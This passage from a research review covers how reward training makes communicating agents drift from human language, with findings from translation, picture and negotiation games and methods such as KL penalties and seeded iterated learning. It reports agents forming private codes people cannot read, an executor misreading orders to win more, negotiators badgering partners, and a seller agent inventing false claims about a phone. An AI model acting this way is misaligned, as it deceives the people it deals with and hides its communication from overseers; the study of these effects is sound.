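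The language-model reward raised the English score from 12.38 to 21.63 when the language model was trained on Wikipedia, and to 25.05 when it was trained on other image captions. The reward restored the form of English better than the meaning of the messages. Lee and colleagues measured how often the agent produced the words in the human translation. With the reward, that rate rose from 57 to 72 percent for words such as "the" and "a", but only from 38 to 39 percent for nouns and from 17 to 18 percent for verbs, and it fell from 32 to 21 percent for adjectives. In the jacket example, the new message was almost perfect English but left out that the jacket was black.

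Adding the image reward brought the figures to 43 percent for nouns, 26 for verbs and 33 for adjectives, and the word "black" came back. The English score rose from 21.63 to 23.65 with the Wikipedia model and from 25.05 to 26.24 with the caption model, close to the original 27.18. These gains in the English score are about as large as the variation between training runs, and each method had only three runs. The researchers found the gains statistically significant, but their test compared sentences from one typical run of each method, so it doesn't show how different another set of runs might be. The image reward alone raised the English score only slightly, to 14.20.

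### Does better English cost reward?

Each addition also improved the German. Lee and colleagues suggest that the restrictions helped by narrowing the range of codes the agents had to search. In this game, then, drift was a by-product of poor training, and it brought no benefit that the agents would have lost by using better English.

For language models that write out their reasoning, Sullivan and Koller prove that training only for correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, whereas imitation does. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. An ideal model would put all its probability on the most likely answer, while people spread theirs over several. By Sullivan and Koller's definition, a model therefore drifts further from people as it approaches the ideal.

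The translation results don't contradict this. The theorem concerns the best possible model, and Lee and colleagues' agents were well short of that, since a network they trained directly from French to German scored 30.73. The theorem also doesn't determine how much any particular cap would reduce performance, and the reduction could be tiny. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested this part of their theory in an experiment.

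Sullivan and Koller tested whether training for correct answers produces more drift than imitation. They trained three small language models on school mathematics problems and had other models guess each answer from part of the written reasoning, without seeing the question. For two of the models, reasoning trained for correct answers was harder to follow than reasoning trained by imitation. The third, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. They conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, though three models and one set of problems are limited evidence for that.

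Copies of the two drifting models, trained on the same problems with different random choices, also had more trouble reading one another than imitation-trained copies did. No second agent took part in this training, but a model that reads its own reasoning to answer can change how it writes and reads at the same time. This may be the same process as in the toy model, with both roles inside one network. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) argues from drift in reasoning that channels between language-model agents must face the same pressure. The argument is plausible, but it relies on an analogy rather than a measurement of agents bargaining.

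### Agents that start with no language

Experiments with agents that start without a language suggest that agents drifting from English are not moving towards a better one. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied such agents in a guessing game in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. Dhruv Batra worked on both this study and the negotiation agents that Facebook announced the same month.

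The game has 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answerer sees one object, and a questioner has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, by exchanging meaningless symbols with the answerer over two rounds. Each agent gains 1 point if the questioner gets both attributes right and loses 10 otherwise. The researchers held back a fifth of the objects to test whether the code would work on combinations that were new to the agents.

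In all three versions of the experiment, the agents scored 100 percent on the training objects. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, a red, filled triangle was 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. This code had no entries for new objects, so the agents' success rate on them was only 25.6 percent.

Next, Kottur and colleagues gave the questioner three symbols, enough for one per attribute, and the answerer twelve, enough for one per value. The agents didn't use them that way. The meaning of the answerer's second symbol depended on its first, and success on new objects reached only 38.5 percent.

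The agents developed a more orderly code when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Each symbol then had to mean the same thing whenever it answered the same question. For example, "1" always meant blue when the questioner asked about colour. Success on new objects rose to 74.4 percent. The test covered only about thirteen objects, but the differences are large. The reward was the same throughout, so the differences came from the restrictions on the channel.

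Someone who hadn't studied these codes wouldn't understand even the most orderly of them. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, a speaker that had learned no English succeeded 98 percent of the time with the listener it had trained with, but 50 percent of the time with human listeners, which is no better than chance.

An invented code isn't necessarily more effective than a human one. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) taught agents a small human-designed language while the agents learned to work as a team. In a hunting game, for instance, the language gave the compass positions of the prey. These agents performed better and adapted better to new partners than agents that invented their own codes. Reward leads agents to a code that works with their current partner, but that code may be far from the best one available.

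### Cheap talk and conflict of interest

The agents in all these experiments wanted the same outcome as their partners. Bargainers have conflicting interests, which affects whether their messages carry any information. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't itself change anyone's payoff, commits nobody to anything and can't be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a well-informed sender can tell a receiver under roughly these conditions in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

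In a simple example, a branch office needs a sum of money between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the branch knows the figure. Head office wants to grant exactly what the branch needs, but the branch wants 0.1 more. If head office believed every request, the branch would ask for 0.1 more than it needs. Head office would learn to subtract 0.1, the branch would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

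A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the branch reports only whether its need is low or high, with the boundary at $m$. Head office grants the middle of the range it hears, so "low" brings $m/2$ and "high" brings $(1+m)/2$. As lecture notes from Columbia University explain, a branch exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages. The grant it would like, $m+0.1$, therefore has to lie halfway between the two grants on offer:

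$$m+0.1=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{2}+\frac{1+m}{2}\right)$$

This gives $m=0.3$. A branch that needs less than 0.3 is better off admitting it and receiving 0.15 than claiming a high need and receiving 0.65, which is far more than it wants. With a conflict of 0.1, the branch can credibly distinguish at most two ranges. With a conflict of 0.01, it could distinguish up to seven, and at 0.25 or more, head office would learn nothing from its messages.

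Crawford and Sobel proved that this pattern holds much more generally. They showed that the sender reveals only which range the truth lies in and that, under some further assumptions, the most informative arrangement becomes more useful to the receiver as the two sides' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later found and corrected errors in one of the proofs without changing the theorem.

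MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, notes that every cheap-talk game also has a worse outcome, a "babbling equilibrium" in which messages carry no information and neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. When one side's gain is the other's loss, no better outcome is possible. When the two sides want the same thing, learning may lead them to a better one. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses a reinforcement learner in Sobel and Crawford's game and finds that, without a conflict of interest, learning rules out many of the outcomes in which messages carry little information, even when it starts from babbling.

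### Negotiators that leave the channel empty

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested the idea on a game similar to Deal or No Deal. Two agents divided up peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knew how much the other valued each item. On each turn, an agent made a proposal and could also send a string of symbols with no set meaning. The other agent saw the proposal in some versions of the game, but in others it had to decide whether to accept after seeing only the symbols. Either agent could end the game by accepting the last proposal, and both scored zero if they ran out of turns.

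Selfish agents, which trained for their own score, didn't learn to use the symbols. Most of their messages were one symbol repeated, whatever objects were being divided, and the two agents took turns taking everything. When they could exchange only symbols, they achieved 75 percent of the highest possible combined score, slightly less than the 77 percent they achieved with no communication. When they could also see each other's proposals, they reached 87 percent.

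Agents that trained for the combined score did learn to communicate. Using only the symbols, they reached 99 percent of the maximum score. The agent that moved second learned to describe its values, and the agent that moved first learned to work out the split. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to recover the second agent's values from the messages. It was right 81 percent of the time for these cooperative agents and 25 percent of the time for selfish ones. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

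Talking helped less than these figures suggest, because the cooperative agents had already reached 95 percent without communicating. When they could see proposals as well as symbols, they scored only 92 percent. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training, which gets stuck on the proposals because they are a ready-made channel. So a shared goal allowed the agents to learn to communicate, but didn't guarantee that they would.

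In another experiment, one cooperative agent played with five cooperative and five selfish partners and developed a code that improved the results. But it used different symbols with different partners. The correlation between the symbol patterns of any two pairs of agents ranged from −0.22 to 0.27, so sharing a member did little to create a common language.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, mentions a second study in which self-interested agents failed to benefit from cheap talk, and notes that most research in the field concerns cooperative agents. Cao and colleagues suspect that their selfish agents failed partly because each game was independent of the previous ones. In repeated games, an agent could punish a partner whose messages had misled it.

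### Do the cooperative results apply to bargaining?

The findings on private codes come from translation, picture and guessing games in which both agents want the same result. Whether they apply to bargaining depends on what a message is about. When two players in Deal or No Deal settle who gets the hat, both need to understand the offer to score at all, so they share an interest in understanding each other even though they disagree about the split. A new word for the hat can therefore spread between selfish agents much as "punk" spread between translators. The drift in Facebook's joint training fits this account.

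An agent that says it needs the hats may gain if its partner believes it, whether or not the claim is true, and the rules include no check on such claims. The cheap-talk result applies more directly to these statements about what an agent values, and it predicts vague or empty messages when the players' interests are far apart. The wording can stay ordinary even when the partner can no longer learn anything from the claim, so a language-model reward wouldn't detect the problem. An equivalent of the image reward would need access to the agent's private values.

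Selfish agents that start with good English may keep talking, even though Cao and colleagues' negotiators were silent. Those negotiators started with no words, and they could say one thing while making a different, hidden proposal. The Facebook agents had already learned from people how offers lead to deals, and apart from habit, talking was their only way to make their final statements match.

Negotiation agents' messages could become unreadable for two reasons. The agents may share a private code, or their messages may have stopped affecting the outcome, in which case the reward doesn't shape the wording. A researcher could tell which by replacing the messages with ones from other games. The deals should change or fall through if the agents are using a code, but the results should stay much the same if the messages have no effect.

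## Which training methods hold agents to human language, and how well do they work?

Agents that choose among messages generated by a model of human language have communicated better with people than agents whose language model is trained directly for reward. But that result comes from a picture game, and researchers have tested few of the other methods with people. Most of the methods below date from 2019 to 2022 and use small networks. The oldest, a penalty for straying from a reference model, is still in use in 2026.

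### A price on unlikely messages

The KL penalty compares the agent with a frozen reference model, usually the supervised model it started from. Training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}[r(m)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $m$ is a message, $r$ its reward, $\pi$ the agent's probabilities and $\pi_0$ the reference model's. The divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(m)/\pi_0(m))$ over the messages the agent sends, so the agent pays for sending a message more often than the reference model would. The number $\beta$ sets the price.

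This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(m)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats, takes one substitution. Solving the formula for $r(m)$ and putting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the agent, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

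Suppose an agent can ask for the book and the hat in two ways. The reference model gives an ordinary sentence a probability of 0.99 and a garbled one 0.01. The ordinary sentence earns 6 points on average and the garbled one 7, because a partner that trained alongside the agent answers it with a better offer. At the optimum, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{odd})}{\pi^*(\text{human-like})}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{(7-6)/\beta}$$

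With $\beta=1$, the exponential is about 2.7 and the garbled message gets about 3 percent of the probability. With $\beta=0.2$ it gets 60 percent, and with $\beta=0.1$ it gets over 99 percent. The two messages are equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.22. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a $\beta$ that preserves English in one game may be far too small in another.

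The penalty therefore discourages drift but rules out only messages with a reference probability of exactly zero. An agent that always sends the garbled message incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$, which one extra point outweighs if $\beta$ is low enough.

The penalty for a likely sentence is small, even if the agent uses it to mislead. Suppose people in some position say "I need the hats" a fifth of the time. An agent that says it every time receives a penalty of $\beta\ln 5$, which is about a third of a point at $\beta=0.2$. A reference model that is given the agent's private values may assign the sentence a lower probability when the hats are worthless to the agent. That raises the penalty, but only to the extent that the people in the training data were honest.

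The penalty for repetition is small for a similar reason. Sullivan and Koller define drift using the divergence in the other direction, from people to the model. By their measure, an agent that can only say "I need the hats" has drifted infinitely far, since it gives no probability to anything else a person might say. Yet the penalty for its first such message is only $\beta\ln 5$. The penalty for later repetitions is larger only if the reference model has learned that people rarely repeat themselves.

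### What the penalty did in conversation

*Sequence Tutor* (Natasha Jaques and others, 2016) set out the objective for models that generate sequences. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and others, 2019) applied it to chatbots. The bots learned from 14,232 recorded exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier bots. Most of the reward came from signs that a person was enjoying the chat, such as positive sentiment, longer conversations and the number of times they typed "ha". The bots also earned reward for asking questions, regardless of how the person responded.

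Without the penalty, one bot asked a question in every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and made every message as long as the system allowed. The bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful. Ninety crowd workers rated the bots on five seven-point scales, including quality and fluency. The ratings totaled 14.0 to 14.7 for the bots with the penalty and 10.6 to 11.9 for the others.

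Those scores are low for scales that add up to 35. People gave the trained bots more of the rewarded reactions than they gave the reference model, but didn't rate the bots' quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which they think left out part of what makes a conversation good.

The picture game gives a more direct measure of understanding. Lazaridou and colleagues started with a speaker that had learned only to imitate human captions, and human listeners picked the right image 78 percent of the time. Training that speaker for reward lowered their accuracy to 62 percent without a penalty and 69 percent with one, so the penalty recovered less than half of the loss. The penalty helped grammar far more. Under a separate language model, the messages had an average log probability of −442 without the penalty and −11.8 with it, close to the original speaker's −8.6.

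Stopping training early may be a simpler way to get the same effect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the agent had moved a set distance from its reference. At the same distance, agents trained with a penalty gained more of the reward measured in training, but no more of the true reward it was meant to approximate.

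### Human examples before and during self-play

Training can also return to human examples instead of penalizing departures from them. The Facebook researchers did this in 2017 by interleaving supervised updates with reward training. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared several schedules for combining the two kinds of training in two cooperative games. In one, a speaker used a made-up language of 60 words to describe objects with six properties. In the other, the speaker described a photograph in English, and a listener had to pick that photograph out of ten.

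In these experiments, training worked better when the examples of human language came before any self-play. Agents that started with self-play invented a code, and the examples later corrected only the words they contained. In a small version of the object game, this left the agents with a mixture of code and human language in which different words meant the same thing. Agents that started with the examples used self-play to settle on sensible meanings for words the examples had left out.

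But in the photograph game, agents did much better when they alternated between supervised training and self-play than when they did all their supervised training first. A round of self-play usually lowered their score on English, though over time the supervised rounds more than made up the loss. Lowe and colleagues interpret the alternation as a search for a language that both fits the human examples and lets the agents win the game.

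Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, but the alternating schedules differed little from one another. Training a population helped more. The researchers trained 50 sets of agents from different random starting points, then taught a single student to imitate them, which presumably removes habits peculiar to one training run. The final tests used human captions but no live human partners.

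Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers on a mixed objective, which added the captioning task to the reward from the picture game, and tested them with human listeners. The listeners succeeded 71 percent of the time when captioning had a low weight and 69 percent when its weight was ten times as large, compared with 78 percent for the speaker that had only imitated captions. The heavier weight made the messages more fluent, but there was no sign that people understood them better.

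### Choosing among human-like messages

Lazaridou and colleagues got their best results by keeping reward away from the language model altogether. They froze the captioning model and had it propose 20 captions for the target image. A separate component, a reranker, then chose one, and only this component trained for reward. The most successful version scored each caption $s$ as

$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto p(t\mid s,u)\;p(s\mid u_t)$$

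where $u$ stands for the two images, $t$ says which of them is the target and $u_t$ is the target image. The last factor is the captioning model's probability for the caption. The other is the speaker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the right image after reading it. A caption that fits both images scores poorly on that estimate even if it is perfectly fluent.

Human listeners succeeded 86 percent of the time with this speaker and 78 percent with the captioning model alone. Two simpler rerankers reached 81 and 78 percent, neither significantly better than the captioning model. A speaker that picked one of the target's human-written captions at random scored 81 percent, and one that picked the human caption that shared the fewest words with the other image's captions scored 87 percent.

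Choosing from a short list limits drift in a way that a penalty can't. Take the garbled message with a reference probability of 0.01. The chance that it appears at least once among 20 proposals is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

so a reranker that always preferred it could send it only 18 percent of the time, however many points it earned. With a KL penalty, a large enough reward can push the figure close to 100 percent.

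The same limit makes it harder for the speaker to use good messages that the language model rarely proposes. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that a more general model, with less information about the situation, may propose 20 fluent sentences that are all irrelevant. Reranking doesn't guarantee correct meaning either, since the speaker that used "tree" for the ground was one of their rerankers. Their experiment with human-written captions also showed that speaker and listener can develop a private understanding of sentences that are true and in good English.

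### Seeded iterated learning

Seeded iterated learning, which Lu and colleagues proposed, lets an agent drift for a short time and then passes on what it has learned through imitation. It borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. The procedure starts with a student that has already trained on human language:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher, and copy the student's partner too.
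2. Train the teacher and its partner for reward for $k_1$ steps.
3. Have the teacher write messages for the training situations, always taking its most probable next word.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages for $k_2$ steps.
5. Freeze the student and train its partner for reward, so that the partner gets used to the new messages.
6. Go back to step 1 with the updated student.

The student never trains for reward. It learns only from the teacher's messages, which it copies for a limited number of steps. The idea is that such a student picks up regular patterns more easily than recent quirks. Results from the translation game support this. In most rounds, a separate language model gave the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's.

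Lu and colleagues first tested seeded iterated learning in a toy game in which a speaker named five properties of an object, each with five possible values. At the start, about 65 percent of the speaker's words and about 65 percent of its partner's answers were correct. Ordinary reward training raised both scores, but the answers improved more than the words, so the partner was sometimes reconstructing objects from wrong messages. Seeded iterated learning did clearly better on both. If the teacher practiced too briefly, imitation kept interrupting the learning, and if it practiced too long, it had already drifted by the time it wrote its examples.

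They then used the French–English–German game, again measuring both languages with BLEU. These figures are changes from the agents' starting scores:

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| First agent frozen | No change | +5.3 |
| Both agents, reward only | −10.2 | +11.3 |
| Both agents, seeded iterated learning | Held steady | +12.6 |

Mixing in human translations created a trade-off between the English and German scores. With a low weight on the human data, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Higher weights stopped the drift. Compared with seeded iterated learning, they produced English scores up to 1.2 points higher and German scores 0.9 to 3.6 points lower.

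The procedure prevents drift only while it is in use. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and switched to ordinary reward training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving. Rare words also remained a problem, and some messages were grammatical but wrong.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tested the two approaches for longer in a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. Agents trained on a mixture of reward and human data kept good English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly lost it. Giving the human data more weight only delayed the collapse. At about the time of the collapse, the training updates from the reward began to oppose those from the human data. One possible reason is that the human data came from TED talks while the game used photo captions.

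Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its agents gave low probabilities to human translations, so they had moved away from human usage in a way that the BLEU score did not show. The supervised variant adds human examples to the teacher's training, while the student still imitates the teacher as before. It ended with the best English score of the methods tested and about the same German score, and it did not collapse. It also predicted human translations better than the original method, though not as well as the simple mixture. Adding the human examples to the student's training instead made training unstable.

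All these results come from automatic scores in cooperative games. Neither paper put the agents in front of people or had them bargain.

### One listener for several tasks

To keep words from changing meaning, Jacob and colleagues proposed sharing one listener between tasks. They tested this in a strategy game in which an instructor gives orders and an executor commands an army. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common orders in a set of human games, so every message was good English. Both agents first imitated people and then trained to win against scripted opponents. For multitask training, the researchers made three versions of the game, each giving the soldier types different strengths. Each version had its own instructor, but all three shared one executor.

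The executor could win more often by misreading some orders. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so it gained by building a spearman when told to build a "swordman". The executor's probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all the types an order might name, came to 2.98 after training on one version of the game and 1.98 after training on three. Multitask training therefore reduced the drift by about a third, whereas it had eliminated drift in the researchers' two-message model.

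Each executor also played with an instructor that had only imitated people. The executor from one version won 48 percent of its games and the multitask executor won 61 percent, but the multitask executor had practiced on three times as many games. With equal practice, the other executor won 59 percent, so most of the gap came from the extra practice. In three other comparisons with unfamiliar instructors, the multitask executor's advantage at equal practice was between two and four percentage points.

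### Learning to bargain from recorded dialogues

A negotiation agent can avoid drifting with a partner by training only on recorded human dialogues. In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a seller this way, using a published set of dialogues about items from Craigslist, a classified advertising site. The agent learned from the outcomes of those conversations, a method called offline reinforcement learning.

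A language model, GPT-2, first learned to imitate the dialogues, with a placeholder wherever a price appeared. A second network, the Q-function, learned to estimate how much reward would follow from sending message $a$ in situation $s$. Training moved each estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\,\max_i Q(s',a_i)$$

where $r$ is any immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation after the buyer replies, and the $a_i$ are possible next messages. If the maximum ran over every possible string of words, it would tend to find nonsense that the network had never seen and happened to overrate. Verma and colleagues therefore took it only over messages that GPT-2 had proposed.

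The agent works much like the rerankers in the picture game. In each turn, GPT-2 proposes five sentences and the system draws five prices between 70 and 100 percent of the last offer. The Q-function scores all 25 combinations, and the agent picks one at random, favouring high scores. A sale earns up to 10 points, with the maximum at the list price, and a rejected offer loses 20, so the reward strongly encourages making a deal.

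Verma and colleagues tested three versions of their seller against five software buyers. The best version closed 89 percent of its sales and earned an average of 67 percent of the list price, counting failed sales as zero. GPT-2 without the Q-function closed 33 percent and earned 21 percent of the list price. An agent built with the 2017 Facebook method closed 78 percent but earned only 28 percent of the list price. The strongest rival, an agent by He and colleagues that planned in dialogue acts, closed 80 percent and earned about as much as the best version. All five buyers were versions of agents by He and colleagues, so they covered a narrow range of bargaining styles.

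Sixteen people then negotiated twice with each of three agents and rated them on five-point scales. The simplest version of the new seller scored 3.5 for resemblance to a human, against 2.5 for GPT-2 alone and 2.1 for one of He and colleagues' agents. It beat GPT-2 clearly on coherence (3.9 to 2.7) but only slightly on fluency (4.3 to 4.1), which is unsurprising since GPT-2 wrote the new seller's sentences.

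Human-like sentences can still be false. In one printed dialogue, a person asked about a used phone whose advertisement mentioned only its condition and the seller's reason for selling. The agent claimed to have bought the phone new from an Apple store and used it for "just a month", and said it came with a charger. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not encourage truthfulness. Real sellers often make such statements, so a model of human dialogue treats them as natural.

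### Asking an expert about unfamiliar moves

Recorded dialogues also contain the habits of the people who took part. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, point out that paid players have a reason to finish quickly, so agents that imitate them agree too readily. In their Deal or No Deal experiments, interleaving supervised updates with reward training produced an agent that reached many Pareto-optimal deals but did poorly for itself. Reward training alone produced an agent that repeatedly made its partner unfair proposals. The partner had rarely encountered such behaviour and couldn't resist it effectively.

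Their solution was to retrain the partner on games completed by an expert. The agents exchanged dialogue acts, such as a proposal or a disagreement, instead of English sentences. After each batch of games, the system found the move in each game to which the partner's model had given the lowest probability. It sent the games with the least likely of these moves to an expert, who took over the partner's side and played to the end. The partner then retrained on those games, while the learning agent continued to train for reward against it. If the expert refused to give in to badgering, the partner would learn to refuse too, and badgering would stop working.

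The expert in these experiments was a model that Kwon and colleagues trained on the full set of human dialogues. They first trained the agents on a deliberately poor selection of those dialogues. They estimated that a human expert would need less than a minute per game, so 50 people could annotate 500 games in about ten minutes.

In simulation, the resulting agent gained a larger lead over its opponents than the one with interleaved updates, and reached more Pareto-optimal deals than the one trained only for reward. The agents ranked in the same order in tests with 101 people. Participants rated the resulting agent among the fairest and most effective, and said they would want it to represent them. However, every agent, including the expert, scored lower on average than its human opponents, and the measure of self-interest was the agent's margin over its partner rather than its own score.

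### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

The KL penalty is now also used to train large language models. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model writes tasks for itself and solves them. The method saves a copy of the model before self-play begins and measures the model's divergence from that copy in every round. Outside dialogue, *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) adds the penalty when training a model for catalyst research, to prevent "language degradation" and changes of format. It estimates the divergence by averaging the difference in log probability over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a sampled answer.

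Supervised training before reinforcement learning is also common, but the examples no longer have to come from people. Bergemann and colleagues had their models imitate negotiations generated by self-play before training them for reward. The models had already learned English from training on large amounts of text. They sent formal offers and messages through separate channels, so a change in wording couldn't alter the price of a deal.

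Much recent work on negotiation focuses on the reward. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewarded a 30-billion-parameter model for the economic results of its bargaining. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares its method with four others, including SPIRAL, on a game in which players trade five resources. As it describes them, the four differ mainly in how they turn game results into a learning signal, and none of the differences concerns keeping the language human.

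That may be reasonable as long as the models start out fluent, but limiting their language can still hurt performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model that switched between English and Chinese as it worked. Penalizing the switching made its reasoning easier to read but worsened its performance. They add that switching may not be drift, because bilingual people do it too.

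### How the methods compare

| Method | Human data it needs | Main fault it addresses | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Enough to train the reference model | Structural drift | Chat and picture game |
| Mixing in human examples | Examples throughout training | Structural drift, some semantic | Picture game and Deal or No Deal |
| Choosing among candidates | Enough to train the model that proposes them | Structural and some semantic drift | Picture game |
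| Seeded iterated learning | Examples at the start; throughout in the supervised variant | Structural and semantic drift | None |
| Multitask training | Examples at the start | Semantic drift | None |
| Offline training (Verma and colleagues) | Recorded negotiations with their outcomes | Structural drift and incoherent bargaining | 16 people, who gave ratings |
| Expert annotation (Kwon and colleagues) | Starting dialogues, plus answers to unfamiliar moves | Degenerate tactics | 101 people, after training with a simulated expert |

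None of these methods directly targets pragmatic drift. Choosing among candidates came closest in the picture game, because the best reranker had to estimate what a listener would understand. It learned to do this by training with a software listener, so it could misjudge people in the same ways as that listener.

The methods also differ in how easily a developer could get the human data they need. Ordinary English is plentiful, and a reference model can learn from it without any negotiations. Offline training needs complete negotiations with known outcomes, which are scarce. Expert annotation needs fewer negotiations, but an expert has to keep supplying answers as the agent finds new ways to bargain.

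## Does it help to train the strategy separately from the wording?

Separating strategy from wording protects an agent's English during reward training, but the agent can still learn to badger its partner. In a separated design, reward training changes what the agent proposes, while a component that this training doesn't alter supplies the sentences. He et al. (2018) tested this with agents that plan in dialogue acts, which are short codes, such as propose(price=50), that record what a message does but not how it is worded.

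### Haggling over Craigslist advertisements

He and colleagues wanted richer conversation than in Deal or No Deal, where most messages are plain offers. They copied 1,402 advertisements for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics from Craigslist in the San Francisco Bay Area and paid Mechanical Turk workers to haggle over them. Both players see the advertisement and the list price. The buyer also has a private target of 50, 70 or 90 percent of that price. Either player can walk away or make a formal offer, which the other accepts or rejects.

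The researchers encouraged players to embellish their descriptions of the goods and to bargain over extras such as delivery. One buyer pleaded that their mother was sick. Messages average about 15 words, twice as many as in Deal or No Deal.

An agent trained for its own gain is rewarded according to the final price $P$. For a seller, the reward is

$$u=\frac{P-M}{L-M}$$

where $L$ is the list price and $M$ is halfway between the list price and the buyer's target. The buyer's reward is $-u$. In one printed dialogue, two people bargain over a ten-year-old television listed at $275, and the buyer's target is $192. They settle on $225, which is worth about −0.2 to the seller and 0.2 to the buyer. If they had failed to agree, each would have scored −1.

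### One turn through two designs

Early in that dialogue, the buyer complains about the television's age and suggests $150. An end-to-end seller reads those words and writes its reply one word at a time. If the sale goes well, training reinforces the wording along with the price.

He and colleagues' seller takes three steps:

1. A parser applies fixed rules, mostly keyword patterns and price detection, and turns the buyer's message into propose(price=150).
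2. A manager, which is a small neural network, sees only the scenario and the acts so far. It picks the next act, perhaps counter(price=245). It works on a scale where 1 is the list price and 0 is 70 percent of it, so $245 is about 0.64.
3. A retriever searches the human dialogues for messages that made a counter-offer in reply to a proposal. It favors those that followed a message like the buyer's, picks one and puts $245 where the original price was.

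Reward changes only the manager. It can make a counter-offer of $245 more likely, but it can't produce a garbled sentence, because people wrote every sentence in the retriever's collection. It also can't change what "$245" means, because the parser's rules are fixed.

Pragmatic drift is still possible in principle. Two managers trained together could start using a question about the item's condition as a signal to accept the last price. He et al. avoided this by training the manager with a fixed partner.

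### Readable but stubborn

The researchers put nine agents online and had Mechanical Turk workers chat with one of them or with another person. Afterwards, the workers rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behavior. The reward-trained agents in this table pursued their own gain:

| Player | Craigslist: rating | Craigslist: agreement | Deal or No Deal: rating | Deal or No Deal: agreement | Deal or No Deal: score |
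|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | 91% | 4.6 | 78% | 5.5 |
| End-to-end, imitation | 3.0 | 75% | 3.8 | 70% | 4.7 |
| Separated, imitation | 3.3 | 84% | 3.2 | 67% | 5.2 |
| Separated, imitation plus rules | 3.6 | 75% | 4.2 | 72% | 5.2 |
| End-to-end, reward | 1.7 | 31% | 1.7 | 33% | 2.9 |
| Separated, reward | 2.8 | 22% | 2.8 | 38% | 3.3 |

Training the strategy separately from the wording made no significant difference to the ratings of agents that only imitated people, but it mattered once reward training began. On Craigslist, the end-to-end agent's three most frequent sentences made up 81.6 percent of everything it wrote. It almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. Two other end-to-end agents, one rewarded for fair deals and the other for long conversations, each used only three sentences.

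He and colleagues left out the supervised updates that Facebook had mixed into its reward training. They therefore compared separate training of strategy and wording with end-to-end training that lacked those updates, and the advantage may be smaller over an agent trained with them.

The separated agent was easier to talk to but no easier to bargain with. It learned to insist on its offer, and its agreement rate on Craigslist fell from 84 percent to 22. The deals it did make were worth 1.00 on average, so it was getting its target price. But if each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, its average with people was

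$$0.22\times 1.00-0.78\times 1=-0.56$$

compared with about −0.11 for the version that only imitated people. In Deal or No Deal, reward training cut its score from 5.2 to 3.3. The manager had learned in acts what end-to-end agents learn in words, because the fixed partner gave in to persistence in both cases.

Hand-written rules worked better. In one version, the manager still chose the type of act, but a rule set the price halfway between the two sides' current proposals. This version earned the highest ratings of the nine agents on both tasks, and people reached agreement with it about three quarters of the time.

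When Verma and colleagues later tested the separated agent that had trained for its own gain, it closed 0, 1 and 11 percent of its sales with three software buyers and 100 percent with two others. In a conversation they printed, a person asked this kind of agent how much an apartment's utilities cost each month, and the retriever returned "yes they are". A person must have written that sentence, but it doesn't answer the question.

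### Letting the model invent the acts

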